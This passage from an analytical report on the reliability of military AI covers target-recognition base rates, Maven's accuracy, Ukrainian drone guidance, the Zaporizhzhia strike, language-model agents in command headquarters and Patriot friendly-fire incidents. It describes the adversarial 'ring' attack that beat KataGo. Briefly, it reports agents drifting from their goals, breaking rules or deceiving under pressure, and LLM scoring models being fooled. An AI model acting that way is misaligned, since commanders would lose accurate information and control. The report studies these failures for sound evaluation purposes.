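The same program can therefore be very useful against an armoured column and nearly useless over a city. The last row shows what happens if fog or a new sensor raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent. The program still finds 99 launchers, but 98 percent of its alerts are now wrong. A commander who looks only at the detection rate would notice no change.

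Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If one object in 1,000 is a target, a program that never flags anything would classify 99.9 percent of objects correctly but find no targets.

A low base rate also spoils calibration, even if the images look exactly like the training data. Developers often train and test with about as many targets as non-targets, because a collection with one target per 1,000 images would be wasteful. In an evenly split collection, 99 percent of the alerts from the program above are correct, so it is well calibrated if it assigns 99 percent confidence to each. Over the province, it still assigns 99 percent confidence, but only 9 percent of its alerts are correct. Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate in the new place, but in wartime the commander is often still trying to find out how many launchers are hidden there.

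False alerts need not lead to mistaken strikes if analysts have time to check every alert and reject the wrong ones. In that case, a program that narrows 100,000 objects to about 1,100 saves them a lot of work. The danger grows when alerts arrive faster than people can check them, or when a weapon acts on an alert without human review.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Maven is the only widely used American system with public accuracy figures. Its early trials took place in favourable conditions. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at an Army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

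By 2024 the American military was using Maven in real conflicts, including against targets in the Red Sea, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg and relayed by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

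*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. No one planned the shift to turretless tanks. Wrecks were common on the battlefield, but a collection of labelled tank pictures would naturally contain mostly intact ones. In 2021 and 2022 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, so even the few it kept had these problems.

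The 60 percent figure is an average over very different conditions. If a fifth of the images showed bad weather and the program got 30 percent of those right, it must have got 67.5 percent of the others right. The software would then have been much less accurate for a unit in a snowstorm than for one in a dry summer.

The comparison with analysts is hard to interpret because Air Force Times does not report how many images each side examined, whether they were the same images, or whether missing a tank counted the same as a false detection. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell what share of Maven's alerts were correct. Analysts also work far more slowly, and a program that finds 60 percent of the tanks in a million images may be more useful to a commander than a person who finds 84 percent in a thousand.

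These figures are too old to show Maven's accuracy today, because image recognition has improved and the Pentagon has had two more years to collect data and retrain its models. But when Air Force Times examined in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the Minab school strike, it still relied on Simpson's figure from 2021 and Bloomberg's from 2024. Outsiders have no comparable later figure for checking how much Maven has improved.

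### Newer evidence from Ukraine

More recent claims have come from the war in Ukraine, but most of them concern following a target rather than recognizing one. Usually an operator finds a target and marks it on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has already identified the target, the software does not have to decide whether it is a tank or a tractor.

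Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That number would rise even with no change in accuracy if the army launched ten times as many drones. The ministry also ran tests in September in which a drone had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from 500 metres or more, lock on to it and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. This is a more demanding test than a set of still images, but Hindustan Times gives no pass rate. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, says the module raises hit rates two to five times. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how often the module would choose the wrong object when searching by itself.

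Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, gave Air Force Times a much less favorable estimate of automatic targeting. He said it catches less than half of targets, because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's experience and not a controlled test, but he had little commercial reason to understate the technology's performance, since his company is developing more autonomous drones. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage. His company leaves the final decision to an operator to protect civilians.

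### Superhuman play with a blind spot

Experiments with the board game Go give reason to doubt that these problems will disappear as learned systems get better. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo stayed fixed while the new program played against it repeatedly and learned from the results. The new program did not play Go well in any ordinary sense, but it eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

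In its most effective strategy, the attacking program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

The natural remedy is to add the losing positions to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training attackers and defenders against each other over several rounds, and replacing the type of neural network that KataGo uses. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won most of their games, usually with another version of the ring. The retrained programs had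 learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle that a ring can be captured.

Fixing a weakness by retraining should be easier in Go than in military target recognition. Go's rules never change, the board has only 361 points, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. A military recogniser has fewer examples to learn from and a far more varied world to deal with, and engineers cannot generate real battles on demand. If developers could not remove one known weakness from a Go program by retraining, they should not assume that adding snowy images to the training data will remove every error that snow causes.

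However, the Go results are weak evidence about how often accidents happen, because the attackers deliberately searched for KataGo's worst positions, which almost never come up in normal games. The results do show that a system can be excellent on average and still contain errors that an ordinary test would miss. How often a recogniser makes such errors by chance depends on its operational profile, the mix of conditions it meets in use. In war that mix can change quickly, and every weapon that carries the same model has the same weaknesses.

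### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence does not establish that a drone strike in Ukraine on 6 July 2026 was the first fatal accident caused by a weapon's own recognition error. The drone, a small Russian Molniya, was flying with about five others towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Nearly all public knowledge of the case comes from a New York Times investigation, which several other outlets have summarised.

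The physical evidence is good but incomplete. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two unexploded drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says that the two intact drones came from earlier attacks.

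Ukrainian officials also said the data on the drone's computer was not encrypted. Specialists who examined the data reported finding terrain images, which the drone could use for navigation, and code indicating which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. This is the strongest evidence that the drone could choose a target by itself, but it comes from one side in the war, and no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed it.

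Investigators inferred that operators had directed the drone to the petrol station and that its software then selected a precise target, probably the propane tanks. The lack of an antenna supports this but does not prove it, since a drone without a radio link could also follow a route programmed in advance, as Rzeczpospolita notes. When Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a similar Molniya with no antenna, he said only that it could indicate autonomous capabilities, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, likewise writes only that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The code, the hardware and the radio silence together make autonomous targeting the most likely explanation.

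It is much less clear why the drone missed. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. If so, the software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly but steered into a wall in its path, which would be a failure of navigation. The software might also have mistaken something on the building for a tank, or lost sight of the right target during the dive. Damage or wind could also have sent the drone off course. No published evidence shows which explanation is correct. To find out, investigators would need the drone's last camera images and the scores its software gave to the objects in them, but any such record on board may not have survived the explosion.

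This attack was intended, so it would not be an accident even if a recognition error were proven. An explosion among the propane tanks could also have killed people nearby.

The strike still shows how well the recogniser in this type of weapon has to perform. Rzeczpospolita reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the New York Times that the system had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, every real petrol station differs to some degree from the training data. Sending the drone to a specific station reduces the problem, because propane tanks are far more common there than in the city as a whole, so an object the software identifies as a tank is more likely to be one. But a drone that drifts a few streets off course loses that advantage. Without a radio link, no operator can see what the software has selected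 or call off the attack. Unless someone recovers the wreckage, the drone's makers may never learn that it selected the wrong target.

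## Language-model agents in planning and targeting

Armed forces are starting to use language-model agents in headquarters, where the agents influence what commanders know and which options they consider, but don't fire weapons. An image recogniser labels one picture at a time, so testers can count its mistakes, but an agent may take a hundred steps to answer one request, and each step builds on the ones before it. As with image recognisers, agents' errors are mostly software failures in the broad sense.

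### What an agent does in a headquarters

Suppose a commander asks an agent for ways to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river. The agent's control program, the orchestrator, sends the request to a language model with a list of tools, such as a search of drone reports and a map of friendly units. The model produces text that can include an instruction to use a tool, for example to search yesterday's drone reports for bridging equipment. The orchestrator runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer, in this case three options for the commander. Along the way, the agent may save notes to a memory for later sessions and pass part of the work to other agents, such as one that calculates fuel supplies.

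*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design of this kind. It points out that an agent that chooses its own sources also determines what information the commander has. If the agent never searches the reports from a ford further north, none of its three options will cover an enemy crossing there.

The main public example is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced on 25 June 2026. The network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with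 the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The department renamed this office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). The technology comes from Palantir, which makes Maven, and from Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the department's January strategy, describes the project as running from campaign planning through execution. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be decision-making and predictive targeting. The office plans to build a common framework first and deploy its first targeting agents within a year, according to CDAO's *Organization* page.

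The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but an agent can still strongly influence which target an officer chooses. If it finds twenty possible targets and presents three, it has eliminated seventeen before the officer sees the list. The department has not publicly explained how the agents rank or discard options, and it does not seem to have published any test results.

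### Invented facts

A language model builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece of a word. This procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. If several reports mention a ship, a port and a weapons laboratory, a sentence that connects them may be likely even if no report supports it. An analyst at least read the chatbot's false finding about the Chinese ship. An agent could use such a finding as a search term, store it in memory and then recommend an operation because of it, all before any person read it.

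Developers can reduce the problem by making the agent cite a report for every statement. An ordinary program can then check that the report exists, but it is much harder to check automatically that the report supports the statement.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) relays an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that some errors may be unavoidable. A language model performs a limited number of calculations for each word or piece of a word it processes. If a task needs more calculations than that, the model cannot work out the answer, but it will still produce one. For example, a supply convoy can visit 20 outposts in about 2.4 quintillion different orders (20 × 19 × ... × 1), too many for a model to compare while writing a two-sentence answer that names the shortest route.

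Sikka's argument is sound for a model working alone, but it applies less to agents, which can call a route-planning program that uses better methods. It also doesn't explain mistakes on easy tasks, such as the chatbot's inaccurate report on the ship's cargo, which required no difficult calculation.

### Different answers to the same request

Developers usually set a language model to pick each word at random from the likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which answers varied even under settings that users expected to remove the randomness. If an agent's first search differs by one word, it can return different reports, and every later step depends on those reports. Two staffs could therefore give the same agent the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake.

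An average success rate does not show this variation. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of attempts at a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks, so its users can learn to avoid the other two. The second solves each task in 80 percent of attempts, so its users can't be sure it will succeed at any of them. Its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

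Better models have not removed the problem so far. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluates 15 models on two sets of tasks and reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in ability. Even the more accurate models gave inconsistent results across runs and did worse when testers reworded a request. They also often misjudged when they were likely to succeed, much like the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser. These results date from February 2026 and do not cover later models.

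### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, then

P(no errors in n steps) = rⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error and a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100. To complete 100 steps without an error 99 percent of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

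| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine tasks out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth request and gets 10 percent of the steps wrong. Its average reliability is still 99 percent per step, but about 90 percent of its 100-step runs are free of errors, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. The remaining runs contain ten errors each on average. Repeating one of these runs may not help, because the agent may misunderstand the request again, and so may a second agent that uses the same model to check the first.

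Self-correction can help even more. If an agent catches and repairs half of its errors, it performs like the 99.5 percent row of the table, and if it catches nine in ten, like the 99.9 percent row. But checking can also damage correct work. If c is the share of errors that the agent repairs and f is the share of correct steps that it wrongly changes, then

effective error rate per step = (1 − r)(1 − c) + r·f

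If an agent gets each step right with probability r = 0.99, and checking its work repairs 90 percent of its errors but spoils 1 percent of its correct steps, its error rate per step is 0.001 + 0.0099, or about 1.1 percent. Its chance of an error-free run over 100 steps is then 33 percent, slightly lower than the 37 percent it would have without checking.

The number of errors an agent can catch depends on the feedback it receives. If it writes a faulty database query, the database returns an error message and the agent can try again. If it mistakes a clinic for a barracks, it gets no error message, and the mistake may become clear only after a strike. Agents may therefore correct themselves well in programming, where they can run the code, but badly in intelligence work.

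The 37 percent figure is a calculation, not a forecast for any real agent. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. If the results were good, those agents either made very few errors or corrected most of them. No one seems to have published values of r, c and f for a military agent, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table best describes one.

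### Memory that goes out of date

In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of the ships and aircraft around it. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on what earlier watches learned. Its memory stores observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. Suppose that at two in the morning it infers from a faint radar contact that a vessel is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at eight sees a fishing boat in the picture and cannot tell that the agent inferred this and nobody saw the boat.

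Correcting an agent's memory can be difficult. Studies that Richard and colleagues review found that old and updated entries can coexist without the agent being able to tell which is valid. If the agent has already passed the old entry to other agents, they may keep acting on it after someone corrects the original. Ordinary databases can have the same fault, as the outdated entry for the Minab school shows.

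The behaviour of an agent with a memory depends on how long it has been running, as the Patriot's did at Dhahran. Restarting the Patriot would have caused little disruption, but clearing an agent's memory deletes everything useful it has stored, so its users have a good reason not to do it. Six weeks of notes could change the agent's behaviour without changing its software version, so a rule that requires new tests after every update would not apply.

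### Objectives that shift under pressure

A commander gives an agent a goal, and the agent breaks it into smaller goals. Suppose the commander asks it to locate mobile missile launchers before dawn, using only images less than a day old. With an hour left and few recent images, the agent might start using three-day-old ones to report more launchers, violating a condition the commander cared about.

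Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure. In other tests, many leading models broke rules or behaved deceptively under pressure to get results, and newer models were not reliably safer. These tests did not involve military agents, but deadlines and incomplete information are normal in a military headquarters. War-game experiments examine a more serious version of the problem, in which a language model escalates a conflict.

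Commanders want an agent to change its priorities when the situation changes, so testers cannot count every change of objective as a failure. An agent might move a reconnaissance drone from the coast to a mountain pass because new intelligence justifies the move, or because the agent has misread what the commander wants. The order is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart testers need to examine the steps that led to it. Richard and colleagues found no standard measure for doing this.

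Tests of agents can themselves go wrong, and in 2026 agents acted on real systems during misconfigured evaluations.

### From test results to the field

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing military test methods can deal with these problems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, which gave eight assumptions in four groups. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

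| Group | What test methods assume | Why an agent strains the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent combines its tools in new ways |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent picks its sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The list of connected systems is fixed | Users add tools and agents after certification |
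| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences spread, and memory links one trial to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent revises its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents respond to text that other agents write during the task |
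| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | The agent may work too fast, and in ways too hard to follow |

To justify fielding a system, testers need an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues find that the argument is the weak part for agents. Suppose an agent produces acceptable plans in 950 of 1,000 trials, and its developers claim that it will do so 95 percent of the time in war. Even if the count is accurate, the developers need a reason beyond the trials to think that the results still apply after the agent has accumulated notes for two months and gained access to three new databases.

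One of the paper's five command scenarios shows how a sensible test can miss a dangerous action. An agent tracks which units are available across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another reassigns the unit that screens the main attacking force, watching for the enemy and protecting the force from surprise. The change would take effect one hour before the attack, leaving the force without a screen when it is most vulnerable.

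Both proposals take a unit off one task and assign it another. Testers who group similar actions could put both in the class "unit reassignment", try only the maintenance unit and pass the agent. They could define narrower classes, but the number of cases grows very quickly. With 30 units and ten possible tasks for each, there are 300 possible assignments and about 2.4 trillion sequences of five. Testers of rule-based software also face enormous numbers of cases, but they can use its rules to work out which cases the program handles the same way. Testers can't do this with a language model because it has no such rules to read.

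### Narrower claims that tests can support

According to the review, testers may still be able to support more limited claims. No current test could establish that the agent in the scenario "allocates forces safely", but testers might establish that it proposes moves only for supply and maintenance units in one theatre, and that a separate program blocks any proposal to move a screening unit unless an officer has authorised it.

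This example combines two of the paper's suggestions, a limited mission and rules that a program can enforce. Makers of driverless cars already limit their claims to stated roads, speeds and weather. War is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions that the description leaves out.

Testers can also evaluate the steps an agent took to reach its answer. An agent might recommend the right bridge after using an outdated map, and a test that scores only the recommendation would miss the error. Reading every step takes a lot of work, so some developers have another language model do the scoring. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the scoring model's false positive rate by up to 90 percent. They conclude that such scoring is better suited to exploration than to certification.

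To measure variation, testers can run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and report the range of results along with the average. They also need this range to recognise a real change in performance later. If an agent's success rate normally varies between 75 and 85 percent from one batch of trials to the next, a fall from 82 to 78 percent is very weak evidence that the agent has become less reliable.

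To detect changes caused by an agent's memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests. Staff would regularly give the copy some of the requests made to the agent in use and compare the answers. A growing difference would show that memory had changed the agent's behaviour, though not whether the change was for the worse. Test results would also have an expiry condition, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Commanders would then keep renewing their approval to use the agent.

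The paper is a careful analysis of documents and includes no tests of agents. It infers the strain on each assumption from how agents and test methods work. It could draw only on public documents, so it may miss solutions that classified programmes have already found to some of these problems. Its interviewees were found through personal contacts, and many of the methods it recommends come from preprints and have not been tried in a command setting. Its case against relying on old test results is still strong, because an agent with a growing memory plainly differs from the one that testers examined, though how much this difference matters in practice is still unknown.

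The largest omission in Richard and colleagues' analysis is supervisability, or whether an operator can control the agent. They identify this as an assumption but do not assess whether tests could support it, because that would take experiments with people. They do warn that officers may come to approve recommendations out of habit. Their analysis therefore leaves open whether operator control works, although it is the safeguard the Department of War relies on most when it says that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

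The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but its January strategy puts speed first. In the strategy memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy also creates a board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI and isn't set by law. Those requirements could include tests of Agent Network, though no public evidence shows that the board has waived any.

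The number of agents will make repeated testing difficult. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office that runs Agent Network, told Congress in May 2026 that the department's general AI platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The agents he described do work such as answering questions about federal law, which is far less dangerous than targeting. But a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If retesting one agent took one tester a working day, retesting 60,000 would take about 240 years of work.

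## Failures that arise between working parts

Even if testers could retest all 60,000 of those agents, they would not have tested the connections between them. Two parts can each pass their tests and still cause an accident together, because one misinterprets the other's output or because both rely on a third part that fails. Such errors in Patriot and Aegis, both largely rule-based, contributed to the deaths of coalition airmen in Iraq in 2003 and to the loss of the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024. Real accidents usually also involve a broken part or a human mistake.

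### How sound parts fail together

Two systems can use the same label for different things. When the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system gave it the track number 4474. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, discusses a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway in which Aegis then automatically switched the airliner to 4131, a number another American ship had entered. When the crew asked about 4474 moments later, the computer had already matched that number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. This would explain why several sailors reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. If the reconstruction is right, Aegis worked as designed both when it renumbered the airliner and when it answered the crew's question.

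Timing can cause a similar error. If a jet flying at 250 metres per second reports its position by radio and the report reaches a ship two seconds late, the jet has already moved 500 metres. If the ship's software merges two tracks only when they lie within 300 metres of each other, it will show two aircraft. The friendly label from the radio report will appear at the jet's old position, and the track at its actual position will have no label.

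When two programs use the same sensor, they can make the same error, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Suppose two identification programs each wrongly report a missile once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. But if both use the same radar and the radar causes the errors, both will be wrong about once in 1,000 cases, so an officer who waits for the second program to agree gets almost no additional evidence that the missile is real.

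The last problem is a dependency that nobody has thought about, such as the one between Gettysburg's helicopter landing and its radar coverage.

Testers cannot try every combination of parts, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A system of 20 parts therefore has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while one of 40 parts has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. At one test a day, the pairs in the 20-part system would take about six months to test and the triples more than three years. If each part can be working, degraded or off, each triple has 27 combinations of states, and testing them all for the 20-part system would take 30,780 tests.

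Engineers can leave out most of these combinations because the parts aren't connected. But their diagrams don't show hidden dependencies, so they may also leave out combinations of parts that affect each other.

How far an error spreads also depends on how tightly the parts are coupled. In air defence, the coupling is tight largely because targets arrive quickly. A missile that appears 60 kilometres away and flies at 1,000 metres per second leaves a crew one minute to respond. Designers could loosen the coupling by making the system wait for a second check, but if the missile is real, the crew might be killed during the wait.

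### One model on thousands of drones

The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023 with $1 billion, aimed to buy thousands of aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. If all the drones used the same model to recognise targets, one blind spot in that model could make many of them fail in the same way (a common-cause failure), as one software fault could across a fleet of ships.

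If 1,000 drones fly a mission together and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to recognise its target, an average of ten will fail. A common cause of failure can leave that average unchanged, but it makes all 1,000 far more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average failures per mission | A typical mission | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
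|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | About 10 drones fail | Practically zero |
| 10% | 10 | About 9 drones fail | 1 in 1,000 missions |
| 100% | 10 | No drones fail | 1 in 100 missions |

A commander can send spare drones to make up for independent failures, but not for failures with a common cause, because the spares will fail too. If the error is to attack the wrong object, each extra drone adds to the damage.

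The middle row is probably the most realistic. Drones that carry the same model see different images, so an odd shadow might fool only one of them. Fog, or a type of vehicle missing from the training data, could fool nearly all of them. An exercise with 1,000 drones on one clear day therefore gives 1,000 observations of the model's response to odd shadows, but only one of its response to the weather.

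Buying models from two companies would help if the models failed in different conditions, but companies that train on the same tank photographs can produce models with the same blind spot. Running one model on every drone also has an advantage, since a single correction fixes them all. The figures in the table are calculated examples and do not describe any real fleet.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

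During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged them a substantial success in their main task. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage.

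The batteries were also involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot fired at friendly aircraft, which were among the 11 targets it fired at in total. It did not fire in the third, but Ding includes that incident when counting friendly fire as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, shot down near the border of Iraq and Kuwait. Both crew members died. British and American officials date this to 22 March, though other accounts give 23 March. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The jet's IFF had failed, so it did not identify itself as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment seemed normal to the aircrew, so they had no reason to take precautions.

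The missing reply alone would not have brought the jet down. Caplin also blamed the wide criteria that programmers had given Patriot for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Such a missile flies fast and descends towards the radar. A jet returning to base can do the same, so criteria broad enough to catch every missile will also catch some jets. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation as factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working on its own, not that it had no crew.

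The crew had about a minute to decide. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The software also seems to have applied the criteria it was given, so this was a failure in the broad sense. It was also foreseeable. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had already shown Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it.

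Two or three days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, but nobody was hurt. Pilots had come to dread flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The battery had wrongly treated the jet as a possible target, and the pilot responded reasonably for someone who believed an enemy was about to shoot. No public account explains why the radar locked on.

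On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile shot him down and killed him near Karbala. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the centre mistakenly labelled the jet's path as a missile track and ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to prepare to launch.

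Ding attributes this error to "ghost tracks", false missile paths that appeared when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. He does not describe the physics, but the way radar measures distance suggests how this could happen. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If the echo arrives after 0.2 milliseconds, the radar places the object 30 kilometres away. But if the echo comes from a pulse that a neighbouring radar sent 0.1 milliseconds before the first radar sent its own, the true delay is 0.3 milliseconds and the object is about 45 kilometres away. The first radar has placed it about 15 kilometres too close. If the interval between the two radars' pulses keeps changing, the error changes too, and the successive false positions could look like the path of a very fast object.

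A test with one battery could never produce this error, however many aircraft took part. The error also undermines the safeguard of checking with a second battery. If both radars were reacting to each other's pulses, the same interference produced both reports, so the second did not confirm the first.

Ghost tracks are the best published explanation for White's death, though not a proven one. Central Command did not say in its summary why the batteries misidentified his jet, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

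| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Patriot | The F-16's pilot | Patriot |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistaken identity | Jet taken for an anti-radiation missile | Battery taken for an enemy missile site | Jet taken for a ballistic missile |
| IFF fault | Suspected power failure on the jet | No public detail | No public detail |
| Ghost tracks | No | No | Probably |
| Links to other units | Battery working alone | No public detail | Two batteries and a command centre shared one error |

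The Defense Science Board found two weaknesses that went beyond any single incident. Mode 4, the military IFF of the time, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. With tens of thousands of friendly flights in the area, even rare IFF failures were likely to leave some jet unidentified. The board also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft were much less well connected than people assumed. They often could not match one another's tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

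### The replacement for Mode 4

The armed forces developed a new IFF, Mode 5, to fix the known problems with the old one. It includes a last query before a weapon fires, which a friendly aircraft can answer even if its transponder is on standby. But the services built their equipment separately, so in June 2013 they held a two-week trial off the East Coast to test whether it worked together. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports the results.

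Equipment on more than a dozen types of aircraft and other systems passed. The test office found deficiencies with Patriot and Aegis, the two systems in the trial most likely to shoot at an aircraft by mistake. Neither could make full use of the new last query. Aegis could not join the trial at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 equipment were wrong.

The trial also exposed a fault that no test of a single system would have found. Some command systems could identify a friendly aircraft but could not pass the identification directly over Link 16, the radio network for sharing tracks, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. Even when an aircraft replied correctly and the first system identified it as friendly, the next system in the chain might not have received the identification.

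The Navy corrected the instructions, and the services planned new software and more joint trials. Eleven years later, Gettysburg's problems included a failure to display Mode 5 replies. No public source links this failure to the 2013 deficiencies, but both involved Aegis and Mode 5 and the same kind of fault.

### How Gettysburg came to fire

Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to undergo a modernisation that upgraded its air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units, which affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination, Business Insider reports.

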